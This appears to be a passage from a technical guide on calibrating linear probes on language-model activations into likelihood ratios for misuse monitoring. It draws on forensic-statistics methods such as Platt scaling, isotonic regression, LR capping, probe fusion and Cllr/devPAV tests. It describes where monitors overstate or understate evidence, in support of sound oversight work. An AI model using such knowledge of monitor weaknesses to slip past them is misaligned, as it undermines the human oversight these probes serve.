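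The conversion needs to be fitted to cases the probe was not trained on, because a probe separates its training cases better than new ones. A linear probe on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 weights, so with 2,000 training cases it can almost always separate the two groups perfectly. The training scores for H1 and H2 would then not overlap, and a conversion fitted to them would produce enormous ratios, even though the scores of new cases do overlap.

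McCarthy, van Zandwijk and colleagues (2025) may have run into this problem in *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones*. They used motion records from phones to distinguish 19 activities, such as running and riding a tram, and built an LR system for each of the 171 pairs of activities. They fitted the conversion to the scores of the training cases. A single decision tree was 83.3% accurate, close to the 85.0% of their preferred classifier, but its LRs were so overstated that on average they were worse than always reporting an LR of 1. A likely explanation is that decision trees easily memorise their training data.

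The resulting LR measures the evidence in the score, not in the full activations. Vergeer (2026), in *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems*, notes that score-based ratios are usually less extreme than ratios computed from the full measurements. Some forensic scientists want to ban score-based ratios for this reason, but Vergeer argues that a well-calibrated score-based system still improves on using the prior odds alone. Because each LR depends on its probe's score, two probes can give the same request LRs of 55 and 20 without either being wrong.

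### Logistic regression

Logistic regression is the most common conversion method, and machine-learning researchers usually call it Platt scaling. It takes four steps:

1. Run the finished probe on reference cases that were not in its training data.
2. Fit the curve p = σ(a + b·s), choosing a and b to make the known labels as probable as possible.
3. Turn p into log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), also called the logit of p. This gives a + b·s.
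4. Subtract the log of the odds of H1 in the reference cases.

The result is

log LR = a + b·s − log(n₁/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of H1 and H2 cases, and the logarithms are natural. The last step is Bayes' rule run backwards. The fitted curve gives posterior odds for the mix of cases it was fitted on, and dividing by that mix's prior odds leaves the LR.

A probe whose output is already a good probability for its training mix needs only steps 3 and 4, with the training odds in place of n₁/n₂. Here is the score of 3 from the worked example, for three versions of the probe that differ only in their training mix:

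| Share of H1 in training | Displayed output | Logit of output | Log of training odds | Log LR | LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 55 |
| 1 in 10 | 86% | 1.8 | −2.2 | 4.0 | 55 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | −2.9 | −6.9 | 4.0 | 55 |

All three agree that log LR = 2s − 2. A reviewer who saw only the displayed percentages would think that the probes disagreed.

The log odds to subtract are those the training procedure effectively used, which may differ from the log odds in the data. Developers often give the rarer class extra weight so that both classes count equally. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (Brümmer and Doddington, 2013) describes weighted logistic regression as a standard tool in speaker recognition. With equal total weights, the effective odds are 1 and their log is 0, so there is nothing to subtract. If one training case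 in ten is H1 and a developer gives both classes equal total weight but still subtracts log(1/9), the LR at a score of 3 comes out as 491 instead of 55.

In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) trained probes to find wrong answers to mathematics problems. They declined to report calibration error because they had trained one type of probe with extra copies of cases from the rarer class and the other with balanced class weights. They treated the outputs only as scores. Their application needed only a ranking, because a reviewer would check the 5% of answers with the lowest scores. At that 5% limit, the main probe caught between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the model's own judgement of its answers did. Gulati and Wunder add that anyone who needs a probability would have to add a calibration stage and validate it separately.

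Subtracting a constant corrects for the mix of cases but not for overconfidence. Suppose an overtrained probe outputs σ(4s − 4), which doubles the correct log odds. At a score of 3 it displays 99.97%, and the LR appears to be nearly 3,000. Fitting a and b on new cases would halve the log odds and reduce the LR to 55, so all four steps are worth doing even for a probe that already displays probabilities.

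The main weakness of logistic regression is that it forces the log LR to be a straight-line function of the score. That is correct when both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, but scores for harmless traffic may well vary more than scores for misuse. If the H2 scores in the worked example had a standard deviation of 1.5, the true LR would peak at about 7, near a score of 3.6, and fall to 1.5 at a score of 6. A fitted line would keep rising and badly overstate the LR at the highest scores.

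Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, raise two other complaints about logistic regression: it needs labelled data that match the case, and it is fairly opaque because it doesn't describe how each group's scores are distributed. They instead propose simple corrections for text length and repetition, the better of which beat logistic regression in about 45% of their tests. However, their authorship method produces scores that are already built as rough log LRs, which most probe scores are not.

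### Fitting a curve to each group

A more transparent approach is to estimate the distribution of H1 scores and the distribution of H2 scores, then divide one height by the other. The simplest version fits two bell curves with a shared width. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average scores of the two groups and σ is their common standard deviation, then

log LR = a·s + b, with a = (μ₁ − μ₂)/σ² and b = −a(μ₁ + μ₂)/2

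The worked example has μ₁ = 2, μ₂ = 0 and σ = 1, so a = 2 and b = −2, the same line as before. The training base rate does not affect the result, because the method describes each group separately. A developer can also plot the curves over the scores to see where they fit poorly.

Allowing the curves different widths removes the straight-line restriction but can produce odd results. With the more varied H2 scores described above, a score of 7 has an LR of 0.3, so an extremely high score would count as evidence of innocence. This could be true, but a developer should look at actual cases with scores that high before believing it.

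Kernel density estimation avoids choosing a shape for the score distribution. It replaces each score with a small bump and adds the bumps together. The result can be very unstable where scores are sparse. Suppose a developer has 1,000 H2 scores, the highest two are 3.3 and 2.7, and the rest are well below. With a bump width of 0.1, the estimated LR is about 43 at a score of 3.3, where the true value is 99, and about 2,700 at a score of 3, in the gap, where the true value is 55. Wider bumps would fill the gap, but they also blur real differences between nearby scores.

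*Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (Negroni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared kernel densities with equal-width bell curves and found only a small difference when the reference data were good. McCarthy and colleagues found the same when they added logistic regression to the comparison. They measured error with Cllr, where lower is better and 1 is uninformative. With their preferred classifier, the average Cllr was 0.504 for logistic regression, 0.511 for kernel densities and 0.546 for bell curves.

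The reference data mattered much more. Negroni and colleagues trained their detectors on real speech altered to imitate the flaws of synthetic speech. When they fitted the conversion on the same kind of imitation, the Cllr was above 1. Fitting it on a pooled set of actual deepfakes lowered the Cllr to 0.638, and as few as 50 examples of each type were enough.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression, also known as the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, assumes only that a higher score never means weaker evidence for H1. It sorts the reference cases by score and treats each as its own block, with an H1 share of 0 or 1. Whenever a block has a higher share than the next block up, the algorithm merges the two and averages the share over all their cases. It repeats this until the share never falls as the score rises. Dividing the odds of H1 in each block by the odds in the whole set gives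 the LR.

Take ten cases, five of each kind, sorted from the lowest score to the highest:

| Cases | Labels | Share that are H1 | LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | H2, H2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3–5 | H1, H2, H2 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 6–8 | H1, H1, H2 | 2/3 | 2 |
| 9–10 | H1, H1 | 1 | infinite |

The method fails worst at the two ends of the scale. In the top row, two H2 cases are enough to produce an LR of 0, which means that H1 is impossible. In the bottom row, two H1 cases are enough to produce certainty that H1 is true. A larger set of cases narrows these end blocks but doesn't remove them. The steps in the middle are also sensitive to individual cases, and Morrison warns that the algorithm overfits because its only constraint is weak. With many thousands of cases, its flexibility becomes an advantage because it can follow a curve that a straight line would miss.

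### A test on medical questions

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, 2026) tried logistic and isotonic regression on probes that detect whether a medical answer is correct. They paired each of 500 exam questions with a right and a wrong answer, then had a language model rewrite every pair in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's words, clinical notes and internet slang. They trained probes on the textbook versions for four open-weight models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. To measure calibration, they grouped the probabilities into ten equal ranges, such as 80–90%, and averaged the gaps between the displayed probability and the actual share of correct answers in each range.

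| | Mean calibration error, all registers | Textbook | Slang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 0.341 | 0.231 | 0.400 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.135 | 0.086 | 0.166 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.234 | 0.094 | 0.308 |

Platt scaling more than halved the error, while isotonic regression removed less than a third of it. Mishra and colleagues attribute isotonic regression's smaller improvement to overfitting, which is plausible because they had only about 100 cases for fitting and 100 for testing. The small test set also inflates the remaining error, because with 100 cases spread over ten ranges, even perfectly calibrated outputs would show an error of roughly 0.1 by chance. Only one of the 16 combinations of model and register had an error below 0.05, the usual standard for good calibration.

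Neither method can correct a bad ranking. For one question about statistics, the raw output was 1.000 for the wrong answer and 0.003 for the right one. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249. Because the classes were balanced, the LR in favour of the wrong answer fell from at least 2,000 to about 4. It still favoured the wrong answer, but it would mislead much less when combined with other evidence.

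The register changed the scale of the scores far more than it changed how well they ranked right answers above wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.775 on textbook prose and about 0.10 lower on average in the other registers. But for Llama-3-8B, the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' words, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for slang. The researchers chose each cutoff on the same 200 cases they tested it on, so some of this variation is noise, though the other three models showed similar swings. A score of 0.9 can apparently be good evidence in one register and poor evidence in another.

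A developer who can identify the register can fit a separate conversion for each register, or add a term for register to a shared formula. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013) describes speaker-recognition software that can similarly include measures of recording quality alongside the score when it fits a conversion.

### The ratio for a flag and the ratio for a score

Many monitoring systems record only whether a score passed a threshold. A flag has its own LR, the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. At a threshold of 2.33 in the worked example, that is 37% divided by 1%, or 37. The exact scores behind the flags have very different ratios:

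| What the report states | LR | Probability of H1 at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score above 2.33) | 37 | 3.6% |
| Score of 2.33 | 14 | 1.4% |
| Score of 3 | 55 | 5% |
| Score of 4 | 403 | 29% |
| Not flagged | 0.64 | 0.06% |

Each row gives the correct LR for a reader who knows only what is in the left-hand column. The LR is 37 if the log contains only a flag, but using 37 when the score is available discards information. About three quarters of the false alarms in this example score between 2.33 and 2.81, where the exact LR is below 37, so using 37 for every flag overstates the evidence against most of the innocent users who are flagged.

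The absence of a flag is also weaker evidence than people may expect. It lowers the odds of H1 by only about a third, because the probe misses 63% of H1 cases at this threshold. A score of −1 has an LR of 0.018, so it lowers the odds more than fiftyfold.

Developers sometimes shift a scale so that zero falls at the alarm threshold. Morrison describes a forensic voice system calibrated this way, with 10% of comparisons between different speakers scoring above zero. Such a scale suits an investigator who can tolerate a 10% false-alarm rate, but its values are no longer log LRs. If the developer in the worked example moved the zero point to 2.33, a score of 3 would appear to have an LR of 3.8 instead of 55.

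### Capping extreme ratios

At a score of 6, the formula in the worked example gives an LR of about 22,000. No developer could check this directly, because only one H2 case in a billion would score that high. Even the LR of 403 at a score of 4 is mostly an extrapolation. Among 1,000 H2 reference cases, one or two would score above 3 and probably none above 4, so the estimate depends on the fitted curve keeping its shape beyond the data.

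Small departures from that shape can change the LR greatly. Suppose one H2 request in 1,000 scores just like a real attack request, perhaps because a novelist has pasted working malware into a chapter. The LR at a score of 6 is then about 960. A developer with 1,000 H2 cases has a 37% chance of having collected none like this, in which case the data would contain no sign of the problem.

Forensic laboratories deal with this by capping the LR. Klomp (2024), in *Consistency Metrics for LR-Systems*, a thesis written with the Netherlands Forensic Institute, gives a simple version of the usual limits, known as empirical lower and upper bounds:

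1/n₁ ≤ LR ≤ n₂

Any value outside the range is set to the nearest limit. With 500 H1 cases and 1,000 H2 cases, a report could therefore give only LRs from 0.002 to 1,000. In the worked example, the upper limit applies to scores above 4.45 and the lower limit to scores below −2.1. McCarthy and colleagues also apply empirical bounds as the last step of their method.

The limits are sensible rules of thumb, not guarantees. If none of 1,000 H2 cases exceeds some score, the true rate of exceeding it could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. The cases also need to be independent. A thousand prompts that a language model generated from 50 templates contain much less information than a thousand unrelated requests, so the cap should be lower.

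A cap also shows how much reference data a decision requires. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, an LR of 1,000 raises the probability of H1 only to 50%. Reaching 90% on the probe's evidence alone would require an LR of about 9,000, and this rule allows an LR that high only with at least 9,000 H2 cases.

### How precise the ratio is

The LR would vary with the sample of reference cases. To estimate how much, a developer can draw a new set of the same size from the existing cases, with replacement, refit the conversion and record the LR at the score in question. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 90% of the results form an approximate 90% interval. Related cases should stay together in the draw. Mishra and colleagues, for example, kept the right and wrong answers to each question together when they calculated intervals for the AUROC, because treating them as independent would have made the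 intervals too narrow.

For the worked example, with equal-width bell curves fitted to the scores, the intervals are roughly as follows:

| Score | True LR | 90% interval with 50 cases of each kind | 90% interval with 500 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 to 1.4 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| 3 | 55 | 17 to 180 | 38 to 79 |
| 4 | 403 | 71 to 2,300 | 230 to 700 |

Fifty cases of each kind are enough to show that a score of 1 is uninformative, but they leave the LR at a score of 4 uncertain by a factor of more than 30. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) studies the same kind of variation by simulation. It draws 100 artificial datasets from distributions whose true LRs are known and plots the 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile of the estimates against the true values. Real cases don't allow that comparison because their true LRs are unknown. An interval from resampling reflects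 only sampling variation, so it can be narrow and still miss the true LR if the curve has the wrong shape or the cases come from the wrong population.

Forensic statisticians disagree about whether to report such an interval. Morrison and Enzinger, in *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?*, argue that experts should. They hold that the LR has a true but unknown value, which the expert estimates from a sample, and that scientists normally report the precision of such estimates. Opponents see the LR as a summary of what the expert can conclude from the available data. They accept that more data might change it, but think the number should already include the present uncertainty.

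*Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting* (2014) applies the second view to speaker recognition with very little reference data. The usual method picks the single best-fitting pair of curves. The Bayesian method averages over all plausible pairs, giving more weight to those that fit better, and reports one LR. The paper argues that reporting a whole distribution of LRs doesn't solve the problem of scarce data. In a simulated forensic scenario, the Bayesian method clearly outperformed the usual one.

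Averaging brings the LR closer to 1 when data are scarce. In the worked example, a score of 4 has an LR of 403 if the curves are known exactly. With the same best-fitting curves, the Bayesian LR is about 220 with 50 cases of each kind and about 50 with 10 of each. It falls because some of the plausible curves put many more H2 cases at high scores, and these curves dominate the average.

The single Bayesian number seems better for anyone who has to act on a score, because they have no obvious way to apply Bayes' rule with a range of LRs. The interval is still useful to the developer and auditors, since it shows whether collecting more cases would change the result much.

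### Combining probes that share activations

Developers often run several probes on the same model, for example at different layers. If two of them each give an LR of 55, multiplying these to get about 3,000 is correct only if the scores are independent within the H1 cases and within the H2 cases. Probes that read the same activations will rarely meet that condition. If an innocent request contains the word "exploit" and this raises one probe's score, it will probably raise the other's too. In the extreme case where the second probe is a copy of the first, the combined LR is still 55.

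Suppose both probes behave like the one in the worked example, and their scores have a correlation of ρ within each group. The correct formula is

log LR = (2s₁ + 2s₂ − 4)/(1 + ρ)

where s₁ and s₂ are the two scores. When both are 3, the LR depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation within each group | LR when both probes score 3 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,981 |
| 0.5 | 207 |
| 0.8 | 85 |
| 1 | 55 |

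With a correlation of 0.8, multiplying overstates the evidence 35-fold. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it gives a probability of 75% instead of 8%. Multiplying also gives the wrong answer when the probes disagree. If one scores 3 and the other scores 1, it gives 55 × 1 = 55, but the correct LR is about 9. A score of 1 is uninformative on its own, but here it is evidence that the 3 was partly due to chance, because probes this similar would normally agree.

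The solution is to fit one conversion to all the scores at once. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) gives the usual formula, which extends logistic regression:

log LR = α + β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + βₙsₙ

The developer fits the weights β and the constant α to reference cases that every system has scored, then removes the base rate as before. If two probes largely duplicate each other, their weights shrink to compensate. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, each weight falls from 2 to 1.1. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* combines scores from several speaker-recognition systems in this way into a single calibrated log LR.

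Negroni and colleagues had some success adding log LRs, which is the same as multiplying LRs. They combined five detectors, each designed to find a different flaw in synthetic speech, such as unnatural pitch or a lack of fine detail. Addition gave a Cllr of 0.638, compared with 0.855 for taking the highest of the five and 0.907 for a small network that weighted them case by case. Because the detectors targeted different flaws, it was more reasonable to treat them as approximately independent than it would be for two probes for the same event. The comparison didn't include a jointly fitted logistic regression, so it doesn't show that addition is the best option even for these detectors.

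Joint fitting needs more data than a single conversion, because every extra probe adds a weight to estimate. It also fails if the probes' scores are correlated differently in live traffic than in the reference cases. The same care applies when combining a probe's score with the verdict of a language model that read the same conversation, since misleading wording can fool both. A developer without enough jointly scored cases can report the LR from only one probe, but should choose that probe before seeing the scores. Picking the probe with the highest LR for each case would overstate the evidence again.

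## Testing whether the likelihood ratios are calibrated

Any of these conversions can produce likelihood ratios (LRs) that overstate or understate the strength of the evidence. To check for this, a developer needs labelled cases that were not used to train the probe or fit the conversion, and a criterion that the LRs should meet on those cases.

Likelihood ratios are calibrated when an LR of 50 occurs 50 times as often among H1 cases as among H2 cases, and likewise for every other value. Vergeer, van Schaik and Sjerps (2021), in *Measuring calibration of likelihood-ratio systems*, put this as "the LR of the LR is the LR". In their example, a system reports an LR of 10 for 50 out of 100 H1 cases and for 90 out of 100 H2 cases. An output of 10 from this system has a true LR of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, so it is weak evidence for H2.

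The test set, like the data for fitting, can contain H1 and H2 cases in any ratio, because the criterion compares rates within each group. But checking one LR value at a time takes a lot of data. In the worked example, 17% of H1 cases and 0.41% of H2 cases have an LR between 25 and 100. A test set with 1,000 H2 cases would contain about four in that range. Four cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 1%, so the LR for that range could be anywhere from 17 to 160. Most tests therefore start with a measure that pools all the cases.

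### Cllr, worked by hand

The most common pooled measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, give the formula:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over H1 cases + average of log₂(1 + LR) over H2 cases]

Each term is a penalty for one case. At prior odds of 1, an LR gives H1 a probability of LR/(1 + LR), and the penalty is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to whichever hypothesis was true. Here is the calculation for six cases:

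| Truth | LR | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | 50 | 0.03 |
| H1 | 8 | 0.17 |
| H1 | 0.5 | 1.58 |
| H2 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| H2 | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| H2 | 4 | 2.32 |

The penalties average 0.59 for the H1 cases and 0.87 for the H2 cases, so Cllr is 0.73. A perfect system would score 0. A system that always reports an LR of 1 gets a penalty of 1 for every case, so its Cllr is 1.

Now suppose the last LR is 400 instead of 4. Its penalty rises to 8.65 and Cllr rises to 1.79. One strongly misleading value has made the set worse than reporting nothing, even though the other five LRs are unchanged. Cllr is designed to penalize such values heavily. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a developer minimizes their expected penalty by reporting the LR they actually believe.

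### Separating discrimination from calibration

A high Cllr can mean that the probe ranks cases poorly or that its LRs have the wrong size. To separate the two, the developer applies isotonic regression, also called pool-adjacent-violators (PAV), to the test LRs. This keeps their order, apart from creating ties, and gives them the best possible sizes for those cases. The Cllr of the adjusted LRs is the discrimination part, Cllr-min. Subtracting it from the original Cllr gives the calibration part, Cllr-cal.

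In the six-case example, the algorithm changes the two lowest LRs to 0 and the two highest to infinity, all correctly. The two in the middle are in the wrong order, so it merges them and gives both an LR of 1. Four cases then have a penalty of 0 and two have a penalty of 1, so Cllr-min is 0.33, which leaves a Cllr-cal of 0.40. With the LR of 400, Cllr-min is 0.54 and Cllr-cal is 1.25, so most of the increase in Cllr from that one value counts as calibration error.

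The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *Assessing LR system performance* includes a simulation that matches the worked example, with two bell curves whose means are two standard deviations apart. The simulation fits a logistic regression, calculates LRs for about 1,000 test cases, and then distorts those LRs in four ways. The last column shows devPAV, a measure explained below.

| Change to the LRs | Cllr | Cllr-min | Cllr-cal | devPAV |
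|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Multiplied by 100 | 2.00 | 0.49 | 1.51 | 1.95 |
| Divided by 100 | 2.13 | 0.49 | 1.64 | 2.05 |
| Squared | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Square root taken | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

None of the distortions changes the order of the cases, so Cllr-min stays the same throughout. Squaring the LRs is the worrying distortion because it could lead a reviewer to the wrong decision, yet it raises Cllr by only 0.10. The overtrained probe in the last chapter's example made this error, turning an LR of 55 at a score of 3 into one of nearly 3,000. Cllr rises so little because few cases have LRs that extreme.

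### No general value counts as good

A developer who obtains a Cllr of 0.51 will want to know whether that is good. Van Lierop and colleagues tried to answer this for forensic science by reviewing 136 publications on automated and semi-automated LR systems, up to October 2022. Of these, 80 reported Cllr, and 45 of the 80 also reported Cllr-min. Use varied widely between fields, with Cllr reported in 93% of the publications on speaker recognition and none of those on DNA analysis.

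The Cllr values followed no clear pattern. The best result on each dataset ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98 in speaker recognition and from 0.12 to 1.66 in face comparison. Some of the variation made sense, since materials such as glass and paint usually gave lower values than signatures. But a Cllr may depend more on the dataset than on the method, and the review found no general threshold for a good one beyond the fixed points of 0 and 1. It recommends that researchers test competing systems on the same public datasets.

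Cllr values for probes are likewise comparable only if they come from the same test cases. A probe with a Cllr of 0.5 on hand-picked attack requests and recipes may be much worse than one with a Cllr of 0.8 on attack requests and defensive security work.

### Reading the plots

A single number can't show where the errors are, so forensic reports usually add plots. A Tippett plot has two curves, with the LR on a logarithmic horizontal axis. One curve gives the share of H1 cases with an LR at or below each value, and the other gives the share of H2 cases with an LR at or above it. In the worked example, the curves cross at an LR of 1 and a height of 16%, so 16% of the cases in each group have an LR that favors the wrong hypothesis. If every LR were 100 times too large, the curves would cross at an LR of 100.

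Squared LRs are harder to spot, because the curves still cross at 1 and are only stretched sideways. Klomp gives a limit that helps detect them. In a calibrated system, the share of H2 cases with an LR of k or more can't exceed 1/k. For example, at most 1 H2 case in 1,000 should have an LR of 1,000 or more, but in the worked example with squared LRs, 3.2 in 1,000 do. The ends of the curves also show the range of LRs that the test covered. If no test case had an LR above 100, the developer should suspect a mistake when a live case has an LR of 10,000.

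An empirical cross-entropy plot repeats the Cllr calculation for other base rates. Cllr weights the two groups equally, as if half of all cases were H1. For a base rate π with prior odds o, the cross-entropy is

π × average of log₂(1 + 1/(o × LR)) over H1 cases + (1 − π) × average of log₂(1 + o × LR) over H2 cases

At a base rate of one half, this equals Cllr. *Deconstructing Cross-Entropy for Probabilistic Binary Classifiers* (Ramos, Franco-Pedroso and colleagues, 2018) interprets it as the information, in bits, that someone who has used the LR still needs in order to know the truth. The plot normally has three curves: one for the system's LRs, one for the same LRs after PAV, and one for a system that always reports an LR of 1. A large gap between the first two suggests poor calibration. At any base rate where the first curve is above the third, a reader would do better to ignore the LRs.

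This plot can show a failure that Cllr can miss. The overtrained probe in the worked example has an expected Cllr of 0.62, which is below 1, but at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 its cross-entropy is 1.7 times that of a system that always reports an LR of 1. H2 cases are so common at that base rate that the penalty from the few with greatly overstated LRs exceeds the gain from everything the probe gets right. A Cllr below 1 therefore doesn't show that the LRs are useful in live traffic unless they are also well calibrated.

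Machine-learning researchers more often use a reliability diagram, which groups cases by displayed probability and plots each group's average probability against its actual share of H1 cases. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration. *Calzone* (Fan et al., 2025), a software package for these tests, also calculates a confidence interval for each group, which matters when some groups are small.

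At low base rates, nearly all the probabilities are small. If the developer in the worked example combined its correct LRs with a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and sorted the resulting probabilities into ten groups of equal width, 99.95% of live cases would fall in the 0% to 10% group. Only about 11 cases in a million would have a probability above 50%. Plotting the probabilities on a logarithmic scale would spread the cases out, but there would still be very few with high probabilities.

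### How large the error is, and where

A PAV plot compares each test LR with its value after PAV. Points below the diagonal are LRs that were too favourable to H1, and points above it were too favourable to H2. Vergeer and colleagues summarised this plot as devPAV, the average distance, in powers of ten, between the PAV curve and the diagonal over the range where the curve is finite. In the Netherlands Forensic Institute's simulation, multiplying every LR by 100 gave a devPAV of 1.95, close to the true shift of 2. Squaring every LR gave 0.79, an average error of about sixfold. Because devPAV averages over the range of LRs rather than over cases, it is more sensitive than Cllr to errors in the rare extreme values, but it doesn't show the direction of the error.

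Hannig and Iyer (2021), in *Testing for calibration discrepancy of reported likelihood ratios in forensic science*, estimate the direction and size of miscalibration separately for each range of LRs. They use the share of H2 cases in a range to predict the share of H1 cases that should fall there. If 4 of 1,000 H2 cases have an LR of about 50, then about 4 × 50/1,000, or 20%, of the H1 cases should too. If only 2% do, the LRs in that range overstate the evidence tenfold. They repeat this for ranges such as 10–100 and 100–1,000 and put a 95% confidence band around each result.

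They applied it to four published forensic systems. One compared car paint by calculating an LR for each of seven chemical measurements and multiplying the LRs together. It discriminated very well, with an AUROC of 0.982, but when it reported an LR of 12,000, it overstated the evidence by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000. The true LR was therefore between 0.12 and 12, so the result might not have favoured H1. Multiplying LRs from correlated measurements may well explain much of this error, and a developer can make the same mistake with several probes on one model.

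The other systems also show that AUROC is a poor predictor of calibration. A glass system with an AUROC of 0.958 understated LRs below 10 and overstated those between 10 and 1,000. The method could not assess its calibration above 1,000 because there were too few cases. A system for comparing inks had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.94, but was much better calibrated than both the glass system and the one discussed above.

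A confidence band also helps users judge whether a detectable error is large enough to matter. In one simulation, Hannig and Iyer fitted slightly wrong curves to 100,000 cases of each kind. The test detected the miscalibration conclusively, but the LRs were off by a factor of only about 3, which many users could probably accept.

Hannig and Iyer criticize the popular shortcut of checking that the LRs of H2 cases average 1. In theory they should, but the average depends heavily on a few very large values. In the worked example, half of it comes from the 2.3% of H2 cases that score above 2. The average can therefore vary greatly between samples, and even an average of exactly 1 doesn't mean that the individual LRs are right.

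### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Two other measures are common in machine learning. Expected calibration error (also abbreviated ECE, like empirical cross-entropy) summarizes a reliability diagram as the average gap from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each group. The groups are usually called bins, as in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*. Narrow bins can locate an error more precisely but contain fewer cases, so their gaps are noisier. The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the displayed probability and the truth, counted as 1 if H1 is true and 0 if H2 is true.

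Here are the expected values in the worked example at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, for a system that always displays 0.1%, for the correct LRs and for the overtrained probe's squared LRs:

| Measure | Always 0.1% | Correct LRs | Squared LRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.006 |
| Brier score | 0.00100 | 0.00097 | 0.0032 |
| Cross-entropy, in bits | 0.0114 | 0.0086 | 0.019 |
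| Cllr | 1 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

Expected calibration error can be low even when a system is badly wrong about high-scoring requests, because so few requests score that high. The system with squared LRs has an error of only 0.006, but for a request that scores 3 it displays a probability of 75% when the correct figure is 5%. The expected calibration error is also zero for the system that always displays 0.1%, even though that system is useless.

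The Brier score does penalise the squared LRs, but a developer would notice only by comparing their score of 0.0032 with the 0.0010 for a constant prediction of 0.1%. Its greater weakness is that it barely reflects how useful a probe is. The correct LRs improve it by only 3%, compared with 25% for cross-entropy. It also barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If H1 is true, the penalty is 0.998 for a displayed probability of 1 in 1,000 and almost exactly 1 for 1 in a million, although the second is a thousand times more misleading.

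For a rare event, cross-entropy at the expected base rate is probably the best single number of the four. A developer can calculate it without a random sample of live traffic by averaging each group separately and then applying the weights. However, the result depends on a handful of high-scoring H2 cases, so adding or removing one can change it a lot.

### Do the calibration metrics measure calibration?

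Forensic scientists disagree about the metrics based on PAV, which include Cllr-cal and devPAV. Vergeer and colleagues defend these metrics on practical grounds. They argue that a badly calibrated system will mislead its users, so developers need a metric that distinguishes well-calibrated systems from badly calibrated ones and gives similar values to all the well-calibrated ones. To compare metrics, they simulated LRs that were correct, too large, too small, too extreme or too weak. The average-LR check and a count of misleading LRs did poorly in many conditions. Cllr-cal did better, and devPAV equalled or beat Cllr-cal in almost all conditions. They recommend using both but prefer devPAV.

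Morrison replied that once a developer has calibrated a system with a simple model such as logistic regression, these metrics mostly measure noise. PAV fits its curve to the same test cases it is judged on. Cllr-cal is 0.40 in the six-case example because it counts the difference between the reported LRs and PAV's zeros and infinities as calibration error, but a perfectly calibrated system could easily have produced the same six LRs.

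Morrison tested the argument with 10,000 simulated datasets, each with 50 H1 scores and 1,225 H2 scores for fitting and the same numbers for testing. The correct LRs, calculated from the known true distributions, had a Cllr of 0.240. After PAV, the Cllr was usually lower than that, a sign of overfitting. In a further simulation, the systems were all perfectly calibrated and differed only in sample size and in how well they separated the groups. The median Cllr-cal still varied 27-fold and the median devPAV 5-fold. Morrison concludes that an expert preparing a case doesn't need a calibration metric and should instead defend the choice of model and data. A Cllr above 1 or an odd-looking plot would reveal any gross error.

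The disagreement is narrow because Morrison limits the argument to systems that are already calibrated and in use on a case, and excludes research, development and the choice between systems. Vergeer and colleagues had assumed normally distributed LRs when comparing the metrics, and Klomp later compared them without that assumption. In Klomp's comparison, Cllr-cal best distinguished good systems from bad ones, while devPAV gave more consistent values across datasets and sample sizes.

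Probe developers do much of the work that Morrison excludes. If they have a raw sigmoid output and two candidate conversions, Cllr-cal can show which is worst calibrated. To test the conversion they choose, they can simulate many test sets of the same size from a perfectly calibrated system and see what values arise by chance. In the Netherlands Forensic Institute's simulation, for example, well-calibrated LRs had a Cllr-cal of 0.02 and a devPAV of 0.12. Only values clearly above the simulated range are evidence of a problem. Hannig and Iyer's confidence bands serve a similar purpose.

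### No metric reveals unsuitable reference data

Morrison's other point is more important for probes. If a developer fits the conversion on the wrong kind of cases and chooses the test cases by the same criteria, testing will not reveal the mistake. In one of Morrison's examples, a court case involved speakers with West Yorkshire accents, and police had recorded some of their speech covertly in a noisy car. The expert calibrated with high-quality recordings of people with standard southern English accents. A test on more recordings of that kind could have gone perfectly even if the likelihood ratios were miscalibrated for the recordings in the case.

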